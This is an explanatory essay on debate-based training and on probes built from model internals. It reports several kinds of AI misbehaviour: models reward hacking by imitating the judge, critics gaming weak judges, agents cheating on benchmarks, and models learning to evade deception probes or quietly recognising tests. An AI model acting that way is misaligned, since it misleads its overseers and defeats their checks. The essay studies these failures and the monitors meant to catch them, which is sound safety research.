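In the original proposal for debate, two models answer a question and then take turns making short statements to a judge, who picks a winner. In one example, the question is where to go on holiday, and one model suggests Alaska and the other Bali. The first model says the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an express passport takes only two weeks. The judge may not have thought of passports, but can weigh the point once a model has raised it.

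Recent training experiments mostly use a simpler form of debate, in which one model answers a question and another criticises the answer. Suppose the question is how many whole numbers from 1 to 100 are divisible by 2 or 5. The answerer gives 70, because 50 of them are divisible by 2 and 20 by 5. The critic replies that this counts the ten multiples of 10 twice, so the right number is 60. A judge who might have accepted 70 can easily check the objection.

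The verdict then sets both rewards. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) ran an AI judge eight times on each debate and gave the answerer a reward equal to the share of verdicts in its favour. If two of the eight verdicts accept 70, the answerer's reward is 0.25 and the critic's is 0.75. The rewards always add up to 1, so each side gains only what the other loses. Reinforcement learning makes winning answers and winning critiques more likely. One model can play both roles, with different instructions for each.

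Developers need the critic only during training. Brown-Cohen and Kenton explain in a post with the same title as the paper that developers would keep only the answerer's first reply, so users would never see a debate.

### Why a weak judge might be enough

The proposal rests on the claim that in a debate "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Irving and colleagues illustrate this with prime numbers. Suppose a model states how many primes there are below about a million, which is too many for the judge to count, and must also state how many are in each half of the range. If the total is wrong, the count for at least one half is wrong too, and the critic points to that half. The model and critic repeat this with the disputed half, and after 20 rounds a single number remains. The judge only has to do some addition and check whether that number is prime.

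If the debaters were perfect, a judge with limited computing time could settle any problem in PSPACE, which is roughly the class of problems a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. A judge who checks a single answer without a critic can handle only NP, the class of problems whose solutions are quick to verify. Irving and colleagues present this as an analogy, since real models are far from perfect debaters.

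One weakness of debate is that the honest side may need an enormous amount of computing to find the false half of the other side's argument. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) describes protocols in which the side with the right answer gets a higher reward on average, even when its computing time is limited. But such a protocol doesn't exist for every question.

Barnes and Christiano report in *Debate update* that, in debates between humans, a dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that nobody could locate. Their simplest example uses RSA-2048, a very large number that is the product of smaller ones. The dishonest debater claims that it has no prime factor below some value X and none above X. The honest debater knows that at least one claim is false, but can't tell which without factoring the number.

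Barnes and Christiano admit that a judge might see through that example, but they believe similar arguments are possible for all the physics questions they studied. If an argument has 1,000 steps and one is false, a judge with time to check 20 has a 2 per cent chance of finding the mistake. Honest arguments can be just as long, so the judge can't reject an argument for its length. Barnes and Christiano concluded that debate may work only for arguments that are small compared with the computing used in training.

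The theory also usually assumes that the debaters already know how the judge will rule, whereas in training they have to learn it. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) proves that in some cases two opponents can't learn the right answers at all, while two cooperating models would make only a fixed number of mistakes. It also gives cases where a few wrong verdicts cause many more errors in learning. These cases are mathematical constructions, so the proofs don't show how often they would arise in real training.

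### Mixed results before 2025

According to Quanta Magazine, language models were too weak to debate in 2018, so Irving and colleagues tested the idea on pictures of handwritten digits. A program shown six random pixels of a picture identified the digit 59.4 per cent of the time. When an honest and a dishonest debater took turns choosing the pixels, the honest one won 88.9 per cent of the time.

The first tests with text were discouraging. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022), Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues gave people 90 seconds with a long story and a written argument for each of two answers. The arguments didn't make people more accurate, although selected quotations from the story did. The same group added counter-arguments in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022). People chose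 correctly 72.2 per cent of the time with arguments and 74.8 per cent without, a difference that could be due to chance.

Later experiments hid the story from the judge. *Empirical Progress on Debate*, a talk published by FAR.AI, describes debaters who could support their claims with verified quotations. The experiments compared debate with consultancy, a stand-in for RLHF in which a single adviser argues for an answer that is wrong half the time. According to Kenton and colleagues' summary, Michael and colleagues (2023) found that debate helped when skilled people argued but not when GPT-4 did. Khan and colleagues (2024) had good results with AI debaters when the judge lacked information. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) had more mixed results when the judge could see everything the debaters saw.

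*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) points out that some of the earlier benefit may have come from debaters fetching evidence. Fetching evidence is useful, but a benefit from it doesn't show that debate helps a judge check reasoning.

Attempts to train models on debate also started slowly. Anthropic was working on it by 2023, as *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* records. This work produced no significant gain in judges' accuracy, according to *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024). That paper reported a gain in its own experiments, but its debaters had to defend assigned answers, half of them wrong, so at the end of 2024 a lab had little evidence that debate would improve the answers its model gave to users.

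### Google DeepMind's training experiment

In August 2026, Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind supplied the best evidence so far. They trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition mathematics. The judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which they left unchanged. It could solve about 67 per cent of the test problems. The model in training started slightly below that level and soon passed it, so the judge was supervising a stronger model.

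The team hid the problems' known answers from the judge and used them only to measure accuracy. They compared debate with ordinary RLAIF, in which the same judge scores each solution without a critique, and with RLVR, which gives an approximate upper limit.

| Training method | Peak accuracy on test problems | With further training |
|---|---|---|
| RLAIF | 72.6% | Accuracy fell |
| Debate | 74.7% | Accuracy stayed near its peak |
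| RLVR | 77.3% | Accuracy levelled off |

Debate closed about 45 per cent of the gap between RLAIF and RLVR. The comparison used three RLAIF runs, four debate runs and one RLVR run. The team estimated a 99.87 per cent chance that debate's peak was really higher than RLAIF's, but warned that this figure overstates the certainty because the model answered the same questions several times.

The steadier accuracy matters more than the two extra points. On mathematics, a lab can see when accuracy starts to fall and return to an earlier version of the model. On a task with no answer key, the lab would see only the judge's rewards, which kept rising under RLAIF while accuracy fell.

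This is reward hacking. Transcripts from the RLAIF runs show that the model learned to insert comments imitating the judge or a critic. About 90 per cent of its solutions contained such comments by 30 per cent of the way through training, and almost all did by 60 per cent. The judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. With debate, the judge's verdicts stayed accurate for much longer.

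However, the critic also learned to exploit the judge. In early trials without a length limit, it wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every debate, and accuracy collapsed. The team fixed this by capping critiques at 50, 100 or 150 words, depending on the run, and subtracting reward for any excess. Even then, the critic raised trivial ambiguities, such as whether a problem meant real or complex numbers. It did this even when instructed to confirm correct solutions, because its reward depended on winning. A short critique may also leave no room to explain a subtle error, and the tangled arguments that worried Barnes and Christiano would hardly fit into 150 words.

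Training with debate was also slower. To keep training stable, the team cut the learning rate, which controls how much the model changes at each step, to a quarter of its usual value. Only half of each batch trained the model to answer, and the other half trained it to criticise.

Further experiments suggest that debate can partly make up for a poor judge. When the team stopped the judge from reasoning before its verdict and limited its reply to under 50 words, RLAIF went wrong sooner. Adding a critique helped, and letting the answerer reply to the critique helped further. With both, accuracy was nearly as high as with an unrestricted judge and a critique alone.

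The team tried a simpler remedy, in which the judge saw two solutions and chose the better one, as in ordinary preference data. It failed because the model learned to exploit the judge faster than when the judge scored one solution at a time. The test was preliminary and used an AI judge, but it gives labs a reason not to assume that the familiar comparison format is safer.

### Do other experiments agree?

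Wells and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment at about the same time with an open model, Qwen3-30B-A3B. According to Kenton and colleagues, the model's answers became more accurate, but the critic learned to win with spurious objections and the judge's verdicts got worse. Kenton and colleagues suggest that the problems were too easy, since the model could already solve most of them before training. That may explain part of the difference between the two results, but DeepMind's own critic behaved in much the same way until the team limited the length of its responses. In both experiments, debate improved the answers and the critic exploited the judge's weaknesses.

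Elasky and colleagues tested a narrower question without training any models: whether a critic helps a weak judge tell right answers from wrong ones. They compared debate with a version of consultancy in which the model defends its own answer and nobody criticises it. They scored the judge using macro-F1, which gives equal weight to how well it recognises correct and incorrect answers.

| Task | Debating model | Judge | Change with debate, in points |
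|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | +14.0 |
| Logic puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | +14.0 |
| Logic puzzles | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | +15.7 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | +1.4, possibly chance |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | −0.2, possibly chance |

In the three successful pairings, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other two, critic and judge were about equally good, and the judge tended to summarise the objections instead of checking them. Each pairing met both conditions or neither, so five pairings can't show which one matters more. *When does debate help a weak judge?*, a later summary by Elasky and colleagues, adds a mathematics setting and describes the condition for success as a minimum level of ability in the judge.

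Most of the benefit came from judges accepting fewer wrong answers, which matters because accepting a wrong answer in training rewards a mistake. A single critique gave almost all of the improvement, so a lab could cheaply test whether its critic and judge meet the conditions before paying for a training run. But good verdicts on finished answers don't guarantee good training, as RewardBench 2 showed for ordinary reward models.

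It is also unclear whether labs need to train the critic. Arcadia Alignment, a research group, imitated training by sampling 50 answers to each question and 50 critiques of each answer, then favouring those that won. Adding a critic made the chosen answers more accurate, but favouring better critiques made no measurable difference. In DeepMind's early trials, however, an untrained critic gave results no better than RLAIF. DeepMind's result deserves more weight because its trials involved actual training, while Arcadia Alignment's main experiment covered only 28 questions. If the critic does not need training, labs could avoid the hardest part of debate, which is training two opponents at once.

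### What would a lab have to add?

A lab that already uses RLAIF has much of what debate needs. DeepMind's experiment shows which parts carry over.

| Part of the pipeline | RLAIF | What changes with debate |
|---|---|---|
| Judge | An AI model scores the answer | The same model also reads the critique |
| Instructions | For the answerer and the judge | The critic needs its own |
| Training problems | Questions without answer keys | Nothing |
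| Reinforcement learning | One role | Two roles, which must stay evenly matched |
| Computing | Writing and judging answers | Writing critiques as well, and more training steps |
| Safeguards | Checks for reward hacking | Length limits and checks on the critic |

Even the 2018 debate proposal borrowed from RLHF. Irving and colleagues expected people to be too slow to judge every debate, so they planned to train a reward model on human verdicts.

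Debate mostly adds difficult engineering. If the critic becomes too strong, as happened in DeepMind's early trials, good answers stop earning more reward than bad ones. Irving and colleagues also feared cycles in which both models learn to be honest, forget how to expose lies, and then start lying again, but DeepMind saw no clear sign of this. When one model plays both roles, learning to criticise may interfere with learning to answer, but separate models would need twice the memory.

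Most of these costs recur with every new model, so in the earlier switching rule they reduce g, the gain from each generation, rather than add to C, the one-off cost of converting. If debate made each model worth $15 million more but needed $16 million of extra computing, no lab should adopt it, even one that had never built a pipeline. These figures are invented, and DeepMind doesn't report what its runs cost.

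It isn't yet clear that debate works better than RLAIF at equal cost. Training the RLAIF model for longer would not have closed the gap, because its accuracy was already falling. But a lab could spend the same money on a stronger judge, and DeepMind didn't compare debate with that option. Where answer keys exist, RLVR gave better results than debate and needed no judge. Debate would be most useful where there are no answer keys, such as in open-ended research, but nobody has yet shown that training with it works there.

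### Why haven't newer labs moved first?

None of these studies reports using debate to train a released model, and Brown-Cohen and Kenton describe it as research they plan to continue. Labs disclose so little about post-training that they could be using debate without saying so. If they aren't, the reason could easily be something other than lock-in, since DeepMind published the first evidence that debate training reduces reward hacking only a few months ago.

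Older labs have also done more with debate than newer ones, the opposite of what we would expect from lock-in. Researchers at OpenAI proposed debate, Anthropic was trying it by 2023, and Google DeepMind ran the most successful experiment. All three had large human-feedback operations. DeepSeek, which reports using few human annotations, has published no comparable work on debate.

Differences in computing power distort this comparison, as they did with RLVR, because debate suits labs that have enough computing power to run slow and unstable experiments. Newer labs also tend to copy published recipes, and no successful recipe for debate was available before August. The evidence against lock-in inside individual labs is therefore stronger than the evidence against a slowdown across the whole field.

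DeepSeek's proof verifier also provides criticism, but no model in that setup is rewarded for defeating an opponent, so DeepSeek didn't have to keep two competing models evenly matched. Other labs may prefer such designs for the same reason.

The more likely causes of the delay are that language models were too weak to debate until recently, that early results were poor, and that critics exploit weak judges. These problems would also hold back a new lab. Missing benchmarks may have added to the delay, but no study has measured that effect.

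### If the judges have to be people

Existing infrastructure could matter more if debate needs human judges. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, asked people to choose between a true and a false statement about an unfamiliar technology, before and after reading a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5. About half began with a false belief about the technology. Debate raised their accuracy from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent, while advice from a single model made no significant difference. In another experiment, a vote weighted by the judges' confidence raised accuracy from 45.8 to 65.3 per cent.

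Results for AI judges were mixed. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9 to 90.4 per cent after reading the debates, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3 to 78.9, though the fall could be due to chance. The AI judges knew far more at the start than the people did, so they had less to gain. The people's score of 57.6 per cent is still poor, since guessing would give 50. The study therefore shows that debate corrected more of the people's mistakes than the AI models', not that people make better judges.

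A lab could afford human verdicts on debates. At five minutes each and $50 an hour, 100,000 verdicts would cost about $417,000, and a reward model could learn from them to predict the rest. Finding good judges would be harder, because vendors have no established product for this work. Labs have also moved much of their judging from people to AI models, so they now make less use of the people and routines that human-judged debate would need.

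## What has slowed the use of interpretability in training?

Debate judges, raters and AI judges with rubrics all see only text. If a model states a falsehood fluently, the text may contain no clue that it is false, but the model's internal activity sometimes does. Interpretability research tries to work out what that activity represents, and a lab could build the results into the reward. But many safety researchers think labs shouldn't train on such signals at all, however cheap they become. This objection mostly doesn't apply to process supervision or debate.

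### From a probe to a reward

As a language model processes text, each of its layers represents every token as a list of numbers called activations, often thousands of them. A probe is a small classifier that estimates from these numbers whether a concept is present. The simplest kind multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and turns the total into a probability:

p = σ(w · h + b)

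Here h is the list of activations, w the list of weights, b a constant and σ the same logistic function as in the Bradley-Terry formula. Suppose a layer had only three activations, 0.5, 2 and −1, and a toxicity probe had the weights 1, 1.5 and 0.5, with b at −1. The weighted sum plus b would be 2, and σ converts this to a probability of about 88 per cent that the text is toxic.

A probe needs few labelled examples. Wehner and Fritz (2025) trained each probe on 500 examples in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*. A probe outputs the probability p that a concept is present, so a lab can use p as the reward for a concept it wants, or 1 − p for one it doesn't. Scoring an answer then takes one pass through a model the lab already has, plus a small calculation.

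### Goodfire's experiment with false claims

The fullest demonstration comes from Goodfire, which sells interpretability tools. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) tried to reduce hallucinations, which are false claims in otherwise plausible answers. A long answer in their tests contained about 64 checkable claims. Checking them takes a capable model with web search, which is too expensive to do for every answer in a training run.

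The researchers used Gemma 3 12B, an open model from Google, and about 20,000 questions that call for long factual answers. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a much stronger model, picked out the claims in Gemma's answers, looked them up and labelled them. The researchers used these labels to train two probes on Gemma's activations, one to find where a claim starts and ends and one to estimate the chance that it is false.

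When the second probe flags a claim, Gemma receives a separate prompt to keep the claim or write a retraction or correction. Gemini also graded examples of these retractions and corrections, and the team trained two more probes to predict those grades.

The team then used those grading probes in place of Gemini during reinforcement learning. The reward for a correction was the probe's score multiplied by scores for readability and relevance, which the original Gemma gave in text. Retracting a claim is easier than correcting it, so the team also steered the model towards three corrections for every two retractions.

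Computing the probe-based rewards for the first 300 training steps cost about $3,818. Prasad and colleagues estimate that using Gemini instead would have cost $344,064, about 90 times as much per graded correction. The comparison appears to cover only scoring during training, not the labels Gemini supplied beforehand.

In its best configuration, the complete system made 58 per cent fewer false claims than the original Gemma. That configuration had the model write 32 responses to each flagged claim and used the probes to help choose one.

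| Source of the reduction | Percentage points | Needs probes after training? |
|---|---|---|
| The trained model makes fewer false claims | 10 | No |
| Corrections placed in the answer make the rest of it more accurate | 35 | Yes |
| The model fixes or retracts flagged claims | 13 | Yes |

A developer who released the trained model without the probes would keep only the 10 points. Adding the probes and corrections to the untrained Gemma cut false claims by roughly 31 per cent. More of the headline figure therefore comes from monitoring answers as the model writes them than from using probes as rewards.

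The trained model made almost as many claims as before, so it didn't improve by saying less. Its scores on standard tests barely changed, apart from a two-point fall on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. Gemini supplied both the training labels and the final grades, so it could have missed the same errors both times, although the team also audited results by hand.

The team also compared the probes with ordinary AI feedback by having Gemma grade its own corrections from 1 to 10. When each method chose among 256 candidates, the probes did better by nearly 15 percentage points. The comparison favours the probes, because they had been trained on Gemini's grades and Gemma had not. A fairer comparison would use a small text-based reward model trained on the same grades.

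### Taking unwanted lessons out of preference data

In Goodfire's other main study, published in June 2026, Bhalla and colleagues keep the preference pipeline but correct what the model learns from it. They use the correction introduced earlier, r′ = r − λs, which subtracts λ times a detector's score for an unwanted concept from the ordinary reward. In the earlier example, answer A has a reward of 2 and answer B a reward of 1. Suppose part of A's reward came from flattery, and the detector scores A at 1.5 for flattery and B at 0. With λ at 1, A's reward falls to 0.5. With β also at 1, a model that preferred A by 2.7 to 1 would now prefer B by about 1.6 to 1.

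The lab still needs r, so it still needs the raters, the comparisons and the reward model. If it uses DPO, it can apply the same correction to the language model's own probabilities. An established lab has more to gain from the correction than a newcomer because it has more preference data to correct.

The lab also has to find out which concepts to subtract. Bhalla and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations into many features that each tend to respond to one recognisable concept. They ran it on Dolci, a public preference dataset, grouped related features, and looked for groups that were more active in the chosen answers than in the rejected ones. Then they trained a model on the data to see whether it changed as predicted. Across the whole dataset, the predictions accounted for about 90 per cent of the variation in how much each group changed, compared with 58 per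 cent for behaviour tied to particular kinds of prompt.

The search found examples that taught unintended behaviour. Some rewarded compliance with unsafe requests, and models did refuse fewer harmful requests after training on Dolci. Others taught models to respond to speculative physics with flattery, or to invent web links on sensitive subjects. A lab could act on this kind of audit by deleting the offending examples, without training on an internal signal.

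In tests on four models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, subtracting a concept was the most consistent way to get models to refuse harmful requests without also refusing harmless ones. Raising λ could make the models more cautious than they had been before preference training, which deleting data can't do.

The method worked less well when concepts overlapped. Detectors for bold text often responded to formatting in general, so correcting for bold text also reduced emojis and tables. Of four narrow behaviours the researchers tried to remove, only invented links fell by a statistically significant amount. General sycophancy hardly changed. The model was already sycophantic before preference training, the data contained little about sycophancy, and a large λ damaged other abilities. A lab couldn't rely on this method to prevent a repeat of the GPT-4o episode.

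Two related techniques change the model's activations during training without changing the reward. A persona vector is the difference between a model's average activations when its answers show a trait and when they don't. In *Persona Vectors* (2025), Chen, Arditi and colleagues added such a vector during training, so that the model didn't have to change as much to produce the trait, and removed it afterwards. This limited the growth of traits such as sycophancy with little loss of general ability. When Bhalla and colleagues tried a similar technique on safety, training partly counteracted the added vector, reducing its effect on the finished model. They got better results by adding it to the rejected answers.

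Concept ablation fine-tuning goes further and removes a concept from the activations, so training can't build on it. Casademunt, Juang and colleagues introduced it in 2025 and tested it on models that start giving harmful answers to many kinds of questions after training on one narrow, flawed task. The method cut such answers about tenfold without changing the training data.

### Does training spoil the detector?

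When a lab trains a model against a deception probe, it can't tell from a drop in flags alone whether the model deceives less or has become harder to detect. Suppose a model gives 100 deceptive answers in every 1,000, and the probe flags 90 of them. The lab penalises flagged answers in training, and afterwards the probe flags only nine. The model may now give ten deceptive answers, nine of which the probe detects. Or it may still give 100, with activations that the probe mostly misses. In the second case, the lab has lost a working detector without reducing deception.

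Training on interpretability tools can make them less reliable, an instance of Goodhart's law that a measure becomes less reliable once people make it a target. Some safety researchers call such training "the most forbidden technique". Nanda (2026), who works on interpretability at Google DeepMind, disagrees with that view in *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*, but describes it as common among people who work on AI safety. Nanda doesn't know whether such training would be good on balance, and thinks it would be a clear mistake not to find out. *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* is similarly cautious, and calls the approach "not-obviously-doomed".

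Wehner and Fritz tested the objection in October 2025 with a small Gemma model that often gave toxic replies to toxic comments. In one set of experiments, the model wrote five replies to each of 10,000 comments. They used a probe to pick the least and most toxic reply to each comment, then trained the model on those pairs with DPO. In another set, they trained the model to imitate toxic comments and penalised it whenever a probe detected toxicity in its activations.

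Each probe's score is the chance that it ranks a random toxic reply above a random harmless one, so guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect probe would score 1.

| Training | Toxic replies afterwards | Accuracy of original probes | Accuracy of retrained probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, pairs chosen by a text classifier | 11% | 0.87 | 0.77 |
| DPO, pairs chosen by one probe | 14% | 0.98 | 0.93 |
| DPO, pairs chosen by ten probes | 15% | 0.99 | 0.99 |
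| Imitation without a penalty | 38% | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| Imitation with a probe penalty | 35% | 0.94–0.96 | 0.96–0.97 |

Before training, just under a quarter of the replies were toxic. With DPO, the probes used to choose the training pairs stayed accurate. Using the text classifier instead, which did not read the activations, reduced detection more. With the penalty, the probes used in training became slightly less accurate, but new probes worked about as well as before.

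Wehner and Fritz suspect the difference comes from how training uses the probe. With the penalty, the algorithm can calculate exactly how to change the activations to lower the probe's output. With DPO, the probe only sorts finished replies, and the model learns from the text.

These results are inconclusive because they come from one run with a one-billion-parameter model, and the toxicity rates are based on 100 test comments, so the gap between 11 and 15 per cent is four replies. The probe was also unnecessary, since toxicity is visible in text. Deception is a more important case, but the evidence on it is mixed. According to Wehner and Fritz's review, Cundy and Gleave found in 2025 that training with lie detectors could teach models either to be honest or to evade the detectors, depending on the set-up. Gupta and Jenner found that reinforcement learning taught models to evade simple probes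 but not some more elaborate ones.

Goodfire's experiment used one of those more elaborate designs and added another safeguard. The probes that set the reward measured a frozen copy of the original Gemma as it processed the trained model's text. The trained model could therefore raise its reward only by writing something different, not by changing its activations. Fact checks by Gemini confirmed that the trained model made fewer false claims, and the probes still worked just as well on the model after training. Prasad and colleagues accept that longer training might change this.

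Freezing the copy protects the detector best, but it also makes the internal signal less useful against deception. The copy's activations reflect how the original model processes a text, not what happened inside the trained model as it wrote that text. If the trained model learned to conceal a fact, the frozen copy might contain no trace of it. Deception is also where labs are least likely to have an independent check, like Gemini's web searches, on whether the training worked.

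### Audits and monitors for released models

None of these studies describes a released model whose developer used an internal signal as a reward, and in February 2026 Nanda did not think leading labs were about to do this. Labs disclose little about post-training, so they may be doing it without saying so.

Labs do use interpretability to examine models before release. Anthropic's natural language autoencoders, for example, translate a model's activations into readable text. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) reports cases from the audit of Claude Opus 4.6 in which the activations indicated that the model was treating a situation as a test, although it never wrote that it was.

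Probes can also improve training without being part of the reward. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) reports that three leading open models, including Kimi K3, cheated in 50 to 96 per cent of attempts at common agent benchmarks. Goodfire's probes caught cases missed by AI monitors that read the models' written reasoning. When a probe detects cheating, a lab could pause the run and repair the faulty environment, much as Anthropic did after auditing its computer-use tasks. Training then doesn't reward the model for evading the probe, because the lab changes the task instead of penalising the activations. Goodfire is still researching how well this prevents models from learning to cheat.

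Anthropic moved further towards monitoring over the year to December 2026. Its interpretability team used to aim mainly for a full account of how neural networks work, but now favours research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*). The team's main priorities are to detect misaligned reasoning that models don't write down and to trace the causes of unwanted behaviour, alongside basic research on how models think and generalise. Google DeepMind's team had made a similar turn from full explanation to practical problems a year earlier (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*).

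One reason for Anthropic's change is that written reasoning is becoming a poorer guide to what models do. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. If labs can learn less from the text, they will depend more on detectors that measure activations, and they will lose more if training makes one unreliable. Lindsey writes that this makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy such detectors. Training a model on a detector that still needs improving is risky, because the model tends to learn to exploit the detector's mistakes.

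### Equipment, unreliable tools or restraint?

Whether internal signals work better than current methods at equal cost depends on the problem. They were far cheaper than a large grader for checking facts, but a text classifier did at least as well on toxicity. Nobody has compared internal signals with a good text-based reward model at the scale of a leading lab, and the studies that favour them most come from a company that sells interpretability tools.

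Infrastructure is a more serious obstacle to using interpretability in training than it was to process supervision. Nanda calls methods that do this "a massive pain to use in current frontier model training stacks". He gives no figures, but this is the most direct statement by someone at a leading lab that existing software hinders one of the three alternatives. Bhalla and colleagues found that changes to the data or the reward disrupt standard training software least. The two views are compatible because the difficulty depends on the kind of training. A lab that corrects a fixed preference dataset can run the answers through a model once, store the detector's scores and then train almost as usual. In reinforcement learning, it has to collect activations for every new answer, and the reward functions in open toolkits receive only text.

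Some of that difficulty comes from scale rather than from past choices. Any lab that trains a very large model has to split it across many processors and generate answers quickly, and both make activations awkward to collect. A new lab could plan for this from the start but would still have to do the engineering. Labs that already monitor activations in their products have some of the necessary software.

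The record of newer companies is hard to interpret. Goodfire had no existing preference pipeline and went furthest with internal signals, which is consistent with lock-in. But interpretability is its whole business, so it would have had reason to do this anyway. Goodfire argues that developers currently can't steer a model during training and that interpretability could let them do so. Investors seem to find this plausible. According to The Cognitive Revolution's *Don't Fight Backprop*, the company raised $150 million at a valuation of $1.25 billion when it announced this research. DeepSeek and Moonshot, which train general-purpose models, built their pipelines later than OpenAI and Anthropic, but their published recipes don't rely on internal signals either.

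A lab may choose not to use interpretability in training even when its existing equipment wouldn't prevent it. As an invented example, suppose a lab could add an internal signal for $3 million and expected to gain $1 million from each of four model generations. By the earlier switching rule, it should add the signal. But if there is also a 30 per cent chance of ruining a monitor worth $5 million, the expected loss adds $1.5 million to the cost, and the lab should not change its training. This isn't lock-in, because a new lab would face the same risk as soon as it wanted a monitor of its own.

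Unreliable tools and restraint are therefore more likely to be the main causes of the delay, with equipment a smaller one. The three also reinforce each other. A lab that considers the technique forbidden has no reason to adapt its training software, and without that software its researchers can't find out at full scale whether the danger is real. They can still learn a lot from small experiments. A team could train an open model to deceive in known ways, penalise the deception with one probe, and use other probes to check whether it had stopped. This wouldn't require a leading lab's training software, so equipment can't explain why there is still so little evidence of this kind.
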